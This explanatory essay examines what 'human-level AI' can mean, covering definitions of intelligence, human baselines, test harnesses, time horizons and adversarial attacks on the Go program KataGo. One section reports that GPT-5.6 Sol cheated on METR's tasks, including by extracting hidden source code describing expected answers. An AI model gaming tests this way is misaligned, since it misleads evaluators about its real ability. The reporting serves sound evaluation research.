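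Hutter invented AIXI, yet he and Leike concluded in this paper that intelligence as Υ measures it is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory.

A program that only predicts the next item in a sequence may make extra mistakes on a badly chosen machine, but it sees the right answer after each prediction, and the number of extra mistakes is finite, though it can be very large for a particular sequence, as *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes. But an agent that expects endless punishment for leaving its chair never leaves it, so it never finds out that it was wrong.

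Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards one of them forever from that point and gives the other nothing. So dominance, which ranked agents without weights in the opening example, can't rank any agents here either.

Defenders of the measure have looked for a "natural" reference machine that would exclude such cases. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion to use the machine with the fewest internal states. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a stable distribution over universal machines based on how easily they can simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. One could also require a short interpreter between the chosen machine and some standard one, but Leike and Hutter reply that someone must then choose the standard machine. A short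 interpreter is also little protection against bad machines like theirs. One of these makes the best agent follow a fixed policy unless its expected reward falls below 0.01, yet ordinary programs need only about seven extra bits to run on it.

Legg and Hutter returned to the question in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., 2026), which they co-wrote. The paper says that the choice of machine is often considered irrelevant in the limit, but accepts that it may matter in practice. It suggests collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it, so that the data would in effect determine the weights. It also considers limiting the tasks to those of "current and future human interest". Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's mathematical guarantees, so the paper mentions a softer version that makes them less probable. Both remedies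 give up the original hope of a measure that does not depend on human choices.

The reference-machine problem means that Υ doesn't give every agent one objective score, but it is a much weaker objection to ordinary comparisons. Leike and Hutter's examples depend on environments designed to reward or punish one particular agent, and they call the reference machines behind these examples unnatural. Nobody has shown that switching between two reasonable programming languages would change whether a person scores higher than a thermostat, though nobody has calculated the scores either.

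### Giving people and a program the same test

In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried a practical test based on the same ideas. Each subject, a person or a program, moved between a few connected cells. Two other characters moved around the same cells, one leaving good rewards and the other bad ones, and the subject had to work out their pattern from experience. The people saw only symbols on a screen, and nobody explained the rules to them. The program used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation.

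The people and the program earned similar average rewards. This result is absurd as a measure of general ability, because the people could also read, plan a journey and learn a new job, while the program could only fill in its table. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues therefore treated the result as a reason to question the test.

The environments were small and each one started afresh, so people had little use for prior knowledge or anything they had learned in earlier rounds. They also could not use language or cooperate with anyone. The test may well have measured how quickly a subject finds a simple pattern of rewards, which Q-learning does well. Removing culture and prior knowledge made the comparison fairer in one sense, but it also removed most of the abilities in which people and Q-learning differ. The experiment is therefore not evidence that people and machines are equally capable, but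 it does give good reason to think that a test can look neutral while leaving out the abilities that matter most.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Chollet proposed a different approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A program that looks up every answer in a table may get full marks without being able to learn anything. Chollet instead defined intelligence as a system's efficiency at acquiring skill over a given range of tasks, taking account of three things:

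- Priors are what the system has before it starts, such as built-in rules or the instincts of a newborn child.
- Experience is the practice or data it then receives.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the test differs from that practice.

In Chollet's measure of intelligence, each task contributes, very roughly, its generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of the system's priors and experience, provided that the system reaches the required skill. Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same strength at a new board game, one after a thousand practice games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent on this measure. Ranking systems this way can reverse a ranking by skill. A program that beats every human at chess after playing more games than a person could in many lifetimes may still learn more slowly than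 a child.

Chollet's full formula also weights each task by how much we value it, so the problem in the opening example remains. Bennett adds that the measure, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on Kolmogorov complexity and therefore depends on the choice of reference machine. He thinks we cannot judge software apart from the hardware that runs it and the environment in which it succeeds or fails.

Chollet avoids the worst of these difficulties by limiting the range of tasks. He is concerned with tasks within human experience, and accepts that intelligence of this kind is "general" only in a limited sense. He mentions a wider category, "universality", for any task that could practically be tackled in our universe, but does not claim that people have it. (The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are his attempt to test this kind of learning.)

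Limiting the tasks in this way makes people a sensible standard of comparison, but it also favours them, because a machine gets no credit for great strengths at other tasks. Chollet himself notes that intelligence tests contain only tasks humans can perform, since it would be pointless to give people tests they could not attempt.

### Are humans general?

Several researchers deny that people are general problem-solvers. If people are, then reaching human level would be a special milestone, and we might expect the first general machine to resemble us.

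Yampolskiy counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People fail this standard because they can't learn some things that computers can do, such as estimating a person's age and sex from a retinal image or recovering a password from the sound of typing. He imagines a company that unveils a "human-level" AI that can't multiply 317 by 913 and defends it by pointing out that most people can't either. By his definitions, an AGI is already a superintelligence, and an AI limited to human abilities is not an AGI. This conclusion follows from the definitions alone, so it doesn't establish how capable the first AI to match people at their own tasks would be.

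Yampolskiy quotes a thought experiment from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If someone cut these fibres in a newborn child and reconnected them in a random but fixed order, no information would be lost. Yet LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points.

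Nobody has done the experiment, but the brain plausibly has the wrong built-in assumptions for this task. The example is less convincing as a limit on what people can achieve. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness, so a scientist with a computer could probably work out the correct order from recordings of the signals. Whether people can solve the problem therefore depends on whether they may use tools, and Yampolskiy explicitly excludes computers.

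Chollet gives an example of two problems that are very similar for a computer but not for people. People are good at finding a short route that visits every point on a map. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, which is to always go to the farthest point not yet visited.

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote on social media that LeCun was wrong and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" and argued that, like a Turing machine, a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

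LeCun and three colleagues replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that the brain is general even in this sense, but they mainly object that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they cannot perceive what they are missing. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is bad at chess. He looks good only because other people are worse, they say, and a program that beats him is not particularly hard to write.

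Both sides use standards too extreme to help much in comparing people with machines. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s could also run any program, so Hassabis's standard does not explain what is special about brains. If failing at almost all conceivable problems makes a system specialised, every finite system is specialised, including both Carlsen and a pocket calculator. When people call humans general, they ordinarily mean that the same person can learn to cook, argue in court and repair a bicycle. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people are remarkably adaptable within the range of tasks they evolved to handle.

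Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. But a system may be quick to learn languages and slow to learn surgery, so someone still has to decide which tasks count. They limit tasks outside the human range to those with "utility" and deliberately leave utility undefined, mentioning economic value and social agreement as options. The missing definition matters a great deal for ranking ability, because it would affect which tasks count, much as the weights do in the opening example.

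Goldfeder and colleagues also expect the best systems to be specialists. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, and argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This is a good argument against a machine that does everything, but a much weaker one against a machine that does everything people care about, since those tasks are limited in number and have a lot in common. Someone who learns to read can use the skill in law, medicine and cooking. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, although it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. Their main example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It shows that a specialist can do superbly, but not that a general system with the same resources would have done worse.

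If humans are specialists, human level is not a natural stopping point for AI, and generality alone is no reason to expect the first general machine to resemble us.

### Limiting the list to tasks people care about

*The Relativity of AGI* makes the broadest case for relativity, arguing that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, the scoring rule and the resources allowed. Its first theorem has a simple proof. An agent that does well at one task and badly at another passes if only the first task ever occurs and fails if only the second does. The proof is correct, but it is an extreme version of the opening example and does not show how much a ranking changes under realistic mixtures of tasks.

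Another theorem concerns small changes in the mixture of tasks. According to the paper's abstract, "arbitrarily small" changes can disqualify a system as an AGI, but the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. An arbitrarily small change can disqualify only a system already close to that limit. Suppose an AGI may fail on 5% of tasks. If we replace 6% of the tasks with one that the system always fails, it no longer qualifies. If we replace only 1%, a system that previously failed on 2% still qualifies, because it now fails on about 3%.

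Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that intelligence is not a property of an agent alone. Just as a battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb only together, they argue, the ability to perform a task belongs jointly to an agent and its surroundings, including its tools, language and colleagues. They conclude that intelligences cannot be compared on one scale. The example does not quite support that conclusion, because we can put two batteries in the same circuit in turn and see which gives the brighter light. We can likewise compare two agents by giving them the same tools and task, although the result may not hold in another setting.

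Limiting the list to tasks people care about removes the most extreme kinds of relativity. Nobody has to count television static, or an imaginary world that punishes an agent for standing up, as a problem worth solving. The weights still matter, but often less than the opening example suggests. Suppose everyone puts the first weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and the third between 0.1 and 0.25. The first is then at least 1.6 times the third, so A is ahead on everyone's weights. Disagreement about weights changes a ranking only if each system is better at something and the weights differ enough to reverse the overall order.

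Comparisons between people and AI often meet the first condition because people and AI have such different strengths. An employer who mainly needs code and one who mainly needs someone to remember clients from year to year could rank GPT-5 and a competent graduate in opposite orders, and both could be right. Separate verdicts for each job would show this disagreement, which a single verdict of "human-level" hides.

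The ranking also depends on whether the list covers tasks people care about or only those they can do. Many people would like to know a protein's shape, but almost nobody could work it out unaided. Leaving such tasks out hides an AI's largest advantages and makes it look closer to human level than it is. If testers include them, the AI may be far ahead overall while still failing at something any office worker can do.

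## How do the human baseline and the test conditions change the result?

Even when everyone agrees on a task, how well an AI does against people depends on how testers run the comparison. The human baseline is the measured human result that testers compare with the AI's score. It may come from leading experts or from casual volunteers. The people and the AI may also have different amounts of time, tools and views of the task.

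Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies to AI a distinction from linguistics and psychology between what a system does in a test (performance) and the knowledge or capacity behind its behaviour (competence). Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists show them an object floating in mid-air, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. They seem to know that things fall but lack the muscle control to show it.

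Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might only be because their vocal tracts cannot form the sounds. Researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn grammar is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak is.

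### Three conditions for a fair comparison

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, and illustrates each with a case from image recognition.

Testers can give the machine human limits. An image-recognition program receives the exact value of every pixel, while people look at a screen through imperfect eyes. Tiny changes to a picture that people can't see, some too small to appear on an ordinary screen, can make a program mistake one object for another. Some researchers took these mistakes as proof that machines and people process images in completely different ways. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several programs and looked for changes that still caused mistakes. To make these programs classify a cat as a dog, they had to add features that looked dog-like to people too, and people who briefly saw the altered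 picture also called it a dog.

Testers can also put people under the same limits as the machine. Some programs confidently label a meaningless pattern of grey bars "crossword puzzle". They have to choose from a fixed list of labels, which doesn't include "grey bars on a swirling background". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the same list, the people agreed with the program more often than chance. At least part of the error therefore came from the list of permitted answers.

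Sometimes a fair comparison requires different test materials for people and machines. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy drops sharply. The accuracy of programs declined gradually on the same pieces, so Ullman and colleagues concluded that people rely on visual features that programs do not use. However, Ullman and colleagues had selected the pieces to suit human vision. When Funke and colleagues selected pieces to suit the programs, the programs' accuracy also dropped sharply. Firestone accepts that needing different pieces is itself a difference between people and machines, but considers it less fundamental.

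One failure remained after all three checks. Kim and colleagues trained nine neural networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. The shapes were easy to see, and people and networks chose between the same two answers, so Firestone concluded that these networks lacked the ability. But the result was about particular designs. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that feedback connections might not be necessary for visual reasoning, contrary to earlier suggestions.

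The same problem affects language models. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Hu and Frank, who showed that incidental demands of a task can hide a model's abilities. For example, a model might give the right answer but lose the mark because the answer is in the wrong format.

Firestone wanted to know whether machines resemble people, but "human-level" is usually a claim about how well machines perform, and his conditions don't always suit tests of performance. A hospital choosing a program to read X-rays has no reason to blur the program's images to match a doctor's eyesight, because the ability to use finer detail is one of the program's advantages. The hospital also can't ignore a superficial weakness that will still be there when the program is in use. Testers therefore have to decide whether to measure the best a system could do or how well it does under the conditions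 in which people will use it.

### Who are the humans?

The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for comparing animals or machines with an inflated idea of human ability. People who laugh at a machine's mistake tend to compare the machine with a skilled person on a good day. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner argues that researchers have examined AI performance critically but have paid little attention to how they choose and score the humans they compare it with.

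Real baselines can err in the other direction and understate human ability. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) discusses a 2023 study that put 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum to ChatGPT and compared its answers with those physicians had posted there. Independent raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the physicians'. This is evidence about how ChatGPT compares with doctors posting on a forum, but much weaker evidence about how it would compare with a doctor who has a patient in the room, can ask questions and is responsible for the outcome.

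Even a careful study can yield several human baselines. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the test-taker works out a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 members of the public, who received at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each correct puzzle. The results give at least four different figures for human performance:

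- People solved 62% of the 13,405 grids they attempted, including grids from puzzles that the developers later rejected.
- After the developers had made their selection, the figure was 66%.
- Grouping the results by puzzle, so that a puzzle with many attempts does not count for more, raised it to 75%.
- At least two people solved every puzzle in the final test, which allows the claim that humans can solve 100% of it.

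Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a fifth figure in its description, an average of 60%. An AI that scored 70% would therefore be above or below the average person depending on how we calculate the average, and 30 points below "humans" as a group.

The 100% figure is the combined score of a panel of people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the test, kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved it in two attempts or fewer. ARC Prize says about nine or ten people tried each puzzle. If ten people each have a 30% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two of them succeed is 85%. A group can therefore meet this standard on most puzzles even if each member fails most of them. Some very hard puzzles will also meet it by luck. If only a ninth of the population can solve a puzzle, there is a 26% chance that at least two of nine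 testers will solve it. Because ARC Prize dropped every puzzle that fell short of the standard, the panel was certain to score 100%.

ARC Prize (2025) points out that AI systems, like people, get two attempts at each puzzle. But comparing one AI with the whole panel is unfair to the AI. It would be fairer to compare the panel with ten different AI systems that got credit whenever at least two of them were right.

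On the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, whether an AI looks better than humans can depend on which people it is compared with. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%, which is above the human average that Morris and colleagues used but well below the 97% and 98% that Chollet and colleagues report for the first two people to try the test's private puzzles. The groups attempted different sets of puzzles, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

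### How much time does each side have?

In 2024, METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in AI research engineering, such as making a program run faster. It gave the problems to 61 human experts and to AI agents built on the best models of the time. When each side had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

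The agents could write and test ideas very quickly, but they gained less from extra time than the experts, who spent part of the first two hours getting to know the problem and then kept improving their solutions. Whether the agents were at human level therefore depended on how much time was allowed, and an employer with a two-hour job could have drawn the opposite conclusion from one with a week-long project. Similarly, chess programs could challenge the best players in fast games before they could beat them in slow ones.

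The RE-Bench scores are out of date because the models tested are two years old. Since then, METR has mainly reported time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks an AI can complete. Time horizons have risen a great deal, but they don't replace the RE-Bench comparison because they don't show whether a person or an AI would be ahead if both kept working on the same problem for another day.

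### How do they see and act?

Firestone notes that programs that beat top players at video games could often see the whole map at all times, calculate at machine speed, and react faster than any person can. Some of their tactics looked almost nonsensical to experts, and he cites a suggestion that machines could play more like people under equal conditions.

Test conditions complicated the comparison between humans and AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) built to play the strategy game StarCraft II. Human players see only part of the map at a time and must move a camera to see the rest. In the matches that DeepMind made public in January 2019, AlphaStar could see its own units and all visible enemy units without moving a camera. It beat each of two professional players five games to nil. DeepMind then trained a version that had to use the camera, and one of the professionals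 beat it in a live game. They played only once, and this version had trained for only seven days, so the camera may not have been the reason it lost.

The final version, published later that year, also used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It ranked above 99.8% of the players on the game's official ladder. This result is much better evidence of strategic skill than the first matches, because AlphaStar could no longer win just by seeing everything or acting faster than a human can.

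Even with these limits, the conditions were not identical. One AlphaStar action could select a unit, give an order and choose a target, which the game counts as up to three actions when a person does it. AlphaStar also didn't have to move a mouse accurately under pressure. Whether to remove these differences depends on the goal. A study of strategy should probably remove the advantage in precision, but someone who only wants to win games should keep it.

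### What software surrounds the model?

A harness is the software around a model in a test, which supplies tools, memory and the loop in which the model acts. On the day it launched in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the same set of games, depending on the harness.

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). A player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels count for more.

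The score for a level compares the AI's number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²,

where *h* is the number of actions in the baseline and *a* is the number the AI took. If the baseline is 20 actions, the scores are as follows.

| Actions the AI took | Level score |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 25 | 64% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 100 | 4% |
| Not finished within 100 | 0% |

The foundation stops an AI once it has used five times the human number of actions. It also limits the credit for using fewer actions than people, capping the ratio *h*/*a* at 1.15 and the score for a whole game at 100%.

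The human baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who finished the level. Excluding players who gave up makes this standard higher than it sounds. Ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the test even if only two of them finished it. If four of the ten finish a level, the foundation uses the third-best result, so the AI is compared with someone who did better than seven of the ten. Choosing a different player would also change the AI's score. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the median finisher took 30, an AI that took 30 would score 100% against the median finisher but only 44% against the second-best player.

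A score of 62.7% therefore does not mean that Astra had 62.7% of human ability. A system could get about that score by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on some levels and never finishing the others. The second is probably closer to what happened. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a frontier model works out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people.

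The two scores came from test harnesses that keep different information between steps. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and compresses the history when it gets too long. Most of the gap remains when both runs use the same reasoning setting. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter (its 99.9% came from the "high" setting). With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

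Under the Standard harness, the model keeps only its own notes from one move to the next, while the human players could remember their earlier moves. To test people under similar conditions, we would need something like a relay, in which a new person took over after every move with only the previous player's notes. So the Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, at least on memory. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same interface. ARC Prize plans to report results from both.

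Earlier models also did better when they could keep their reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, finished all six levels once the harness retained its reasoning and compressed its history. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's benchmark score of 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement, rather than with the 99.9% that some news reports used.

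Some harnesses add human knowledge of the task as well as memory. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built after studying a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0.0% with and without that harness. The 97.1% score shows that the model could read the grid and play through the test's interface, so the format alone didn't explain its failure. But the researchers deserve some of the credit for that score. Preserving a model's own reasoning, by contrast, helps with any long task and doesn't tell the model how to play.

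Astra's action counts are more informative than its percentage score. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The limit on credit hides most of this lead, much as the ten-point cap does in Hendrycks and colleagues' scores. A system that needs about half as many actions as the median successful player is well above parity with that player, although Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, in a statement published by OpenAI, described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". To be superhuman at these games, Astra would have to beat the best players, which this comparison doesn't establish. ARC Prize also doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

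### How often must it succeed?

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimates it from more than 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A 50% time horizon of five hours means the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person five hours. The model itself may take much more or much less time.

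On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. A lower figure at 80% is to be expected, because longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. But the drop is larger than this alone would explain. If the model had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its probability of success would be

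*p* = 2^(−*t*/*T*),

where *t* is the length of the task and *T* is the 50% time horizon, here 289 minutes. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives *t* = 289 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 93 minutes. The measured figure was less than a third of that.

Opus 4.5 failed at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length require different skills. The model will fail a short task if it lacks a skill the task needs, but it may complete some very long tasks that suit its strengths. That would fit the uneven abilities of other models.

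Opus 4.5 would fail about one in five tasks that take a person 27 minutes, so an employer who read only the first figure might wrongly expect it to do half a day's work unsupervised. Whether this failure rate is below human level depends on how often people fail at the same tasks, which a time horizon doesn't measure. A time horizon is based on how long people take to do the tasks, so it also depends on who those people are. If the people METR timed took twice as long as a programmer who already knew the code, a five-hour horizon would equal two and a half hours of that programmer's work.

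The estimates are also uncertain. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, was 2 hours 42 minutes at 50% success, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

### What counts as success?

METR (2026) found in testing GPT-5.6 Sol that the scoring rules can matter even more than the success rate. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR counts exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

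| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

Each method has a problem. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completed the task as instructed, but may underestimate its ability, because a model that took a forbidden shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids guessing, but left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. The resulting estimate of 270 hours is also far longer than any task in the set, so it relies on extending a curve well beyond the data.

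The distinction between performance and competence applies here too, because the cheating attempts show what GPT-5.6 Sol did but not whether it could have solved the tasks by permitted means. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a small change in wording might change all three figures.

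The strictest count is probably the most relevant to someone deciding whether to use the model, since a client who asked for working software would not accept a program that merely passed the tests. The ability to find and exploit faults still matters in itself to someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored its instructions.

### At what cost?

An AI may reach a human score only at a price that no one would pay a person. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report that the version of o3 OpenAI later released to the public scored 53% at its medium setting. AI Impacts distinguishes between human-level "at any cost" and "at human cost". The preview met the first standard because it beat the usual human baseline, but it would have fallen far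 short of the second.

Better performance can cost less. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025, people averaged 60% at $17 per puzzle, while OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1% at $200, according to the news site eWeek. Astra's best run on the 55 ARC-AGI-3 games cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. Its much weaker run with the Standard harness cost $26,098. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) with the Provider Adapter.

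ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. By that measure, Astra's best run cost about 27 times as much as a person. But people often fail. If only two in ten finish a particular game, each finished game costs about $69, and Astra is about five times as expensive. ARC Prize also estimates the cost of the energy a player's brain uses, which at electricity prices is less than a tenth of a cent per game. That figure is hard to compare with Astra's bill, because a company's price has to cover computers and staff as well as power, while the estimate for people leaves out their food, upbringing and time.

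### What should a claim of "human-level" state?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also asks for any differences between the human test and the AI test, and for an explanation if there is no human baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found that the reports included many of the recommended details inconsistently and omitted some.

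A sound claim that an AI is human-level at some task needs to state:

- which tasks the test contains, and whether the developers removed tasks that people failed;
- how many people took part, who they were, and whether the baseline is their average, their median or their best result;
- whether the baseline includes people who gave up or failed;
- how much time and how many attempts each side had;
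- what each side could see and do, and which tools it could use;
- which version of the model the testers used, with what reasoning setting and harness;
- the required success rate, the scoring rule, any limit on high scores and the treatment of cheating;
- the uncertainty in the result;
- the cost of each side's work.

Stated carefully, the claim about Astra is that it used fewer actions than the median successful first-time player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels when run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter harness. Readers can check part of the human baseline using the 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing the 25 public games, which were released with ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

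## Why do systems that win in one setting fail in another?

A system can be better than people on average but still fail at cases that people find easy. Suppose a program is right in 99.9% of ordinary cases and always wrong in one unusual kind of case, while a person is right 98% of the time in both. If one case in a thousand is unusual, the program scores 99.8% and beats the person. If three in a hundred are unusual, it scores about 97% and falls behind. If an opponent can choose the cases and picks only unusual ones, the program scores zero.

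Training tends to leave such gaps because a system that learns from examples, or from its own games, gets a lot of practice in common situations and almost none in rare ones. Developers usually test it on more cases from the same source, so a high score is weak evidence of how it will handle the rare ones. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it encounters later.

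### How a weak player beat KataGo

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, which learned by playing against itself, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. With enough time to look ahead, it is far stronger than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's neural network to see which moves the network rated highly. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

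The adversary's results depended on how many positions KataGo examined before each move:

| Positions KataGo examined | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

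Yet the adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and when the team let the public play it online, it ranked at about beginner level. No single ranking of strength can describe these results, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would easily beat the adversary.

The adversary wins by setting a trap:

1. It places a small group of stones that looks lost.
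2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones form a closed ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The adversary captures the whole ring, which is usually enough to win.

KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that someone who had played for only a few months might find. But it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it misjudge groups that loop round to connect to themselves. Such groups are very rare in normal play, so KataGo had little practice with them. Looking further ahead helps only up to a point. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost, it still chose a losing move after examining a billion positions.

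People can use the same trap. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon won almost no games. But Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired KataGo, and it then used a slightly different version of the trap to win 47% of games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

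Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- Practice with hand-made ring positions. KataGo's developers kept this up and added new examples, but a new adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.
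- Repeated attack and defence. Over nine rounds, an adversary looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. The final KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. A new one then won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, after training with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program.
- A different kind of neural network. Tseng and colleagues built a professional-level Go program on a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently, and it fell for the ring trap too.

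The third result suggests that the weakness does not come from KataGo's type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides avoid. The defences did make attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more deeply. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make the program impractical to exploit.

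### A missing ability or a blind spot?

Firestone's distinction between performance and competence is hard to apply to KataGo. The failure looks like a missing ability, because more time per move often does not correct it and training on one ring carried over poorly to rings of a slightly different shape, though people find all these rings about equally easy. KataGo seems to have learned about particular shapes rather than a general rule for when a ring is in danger.

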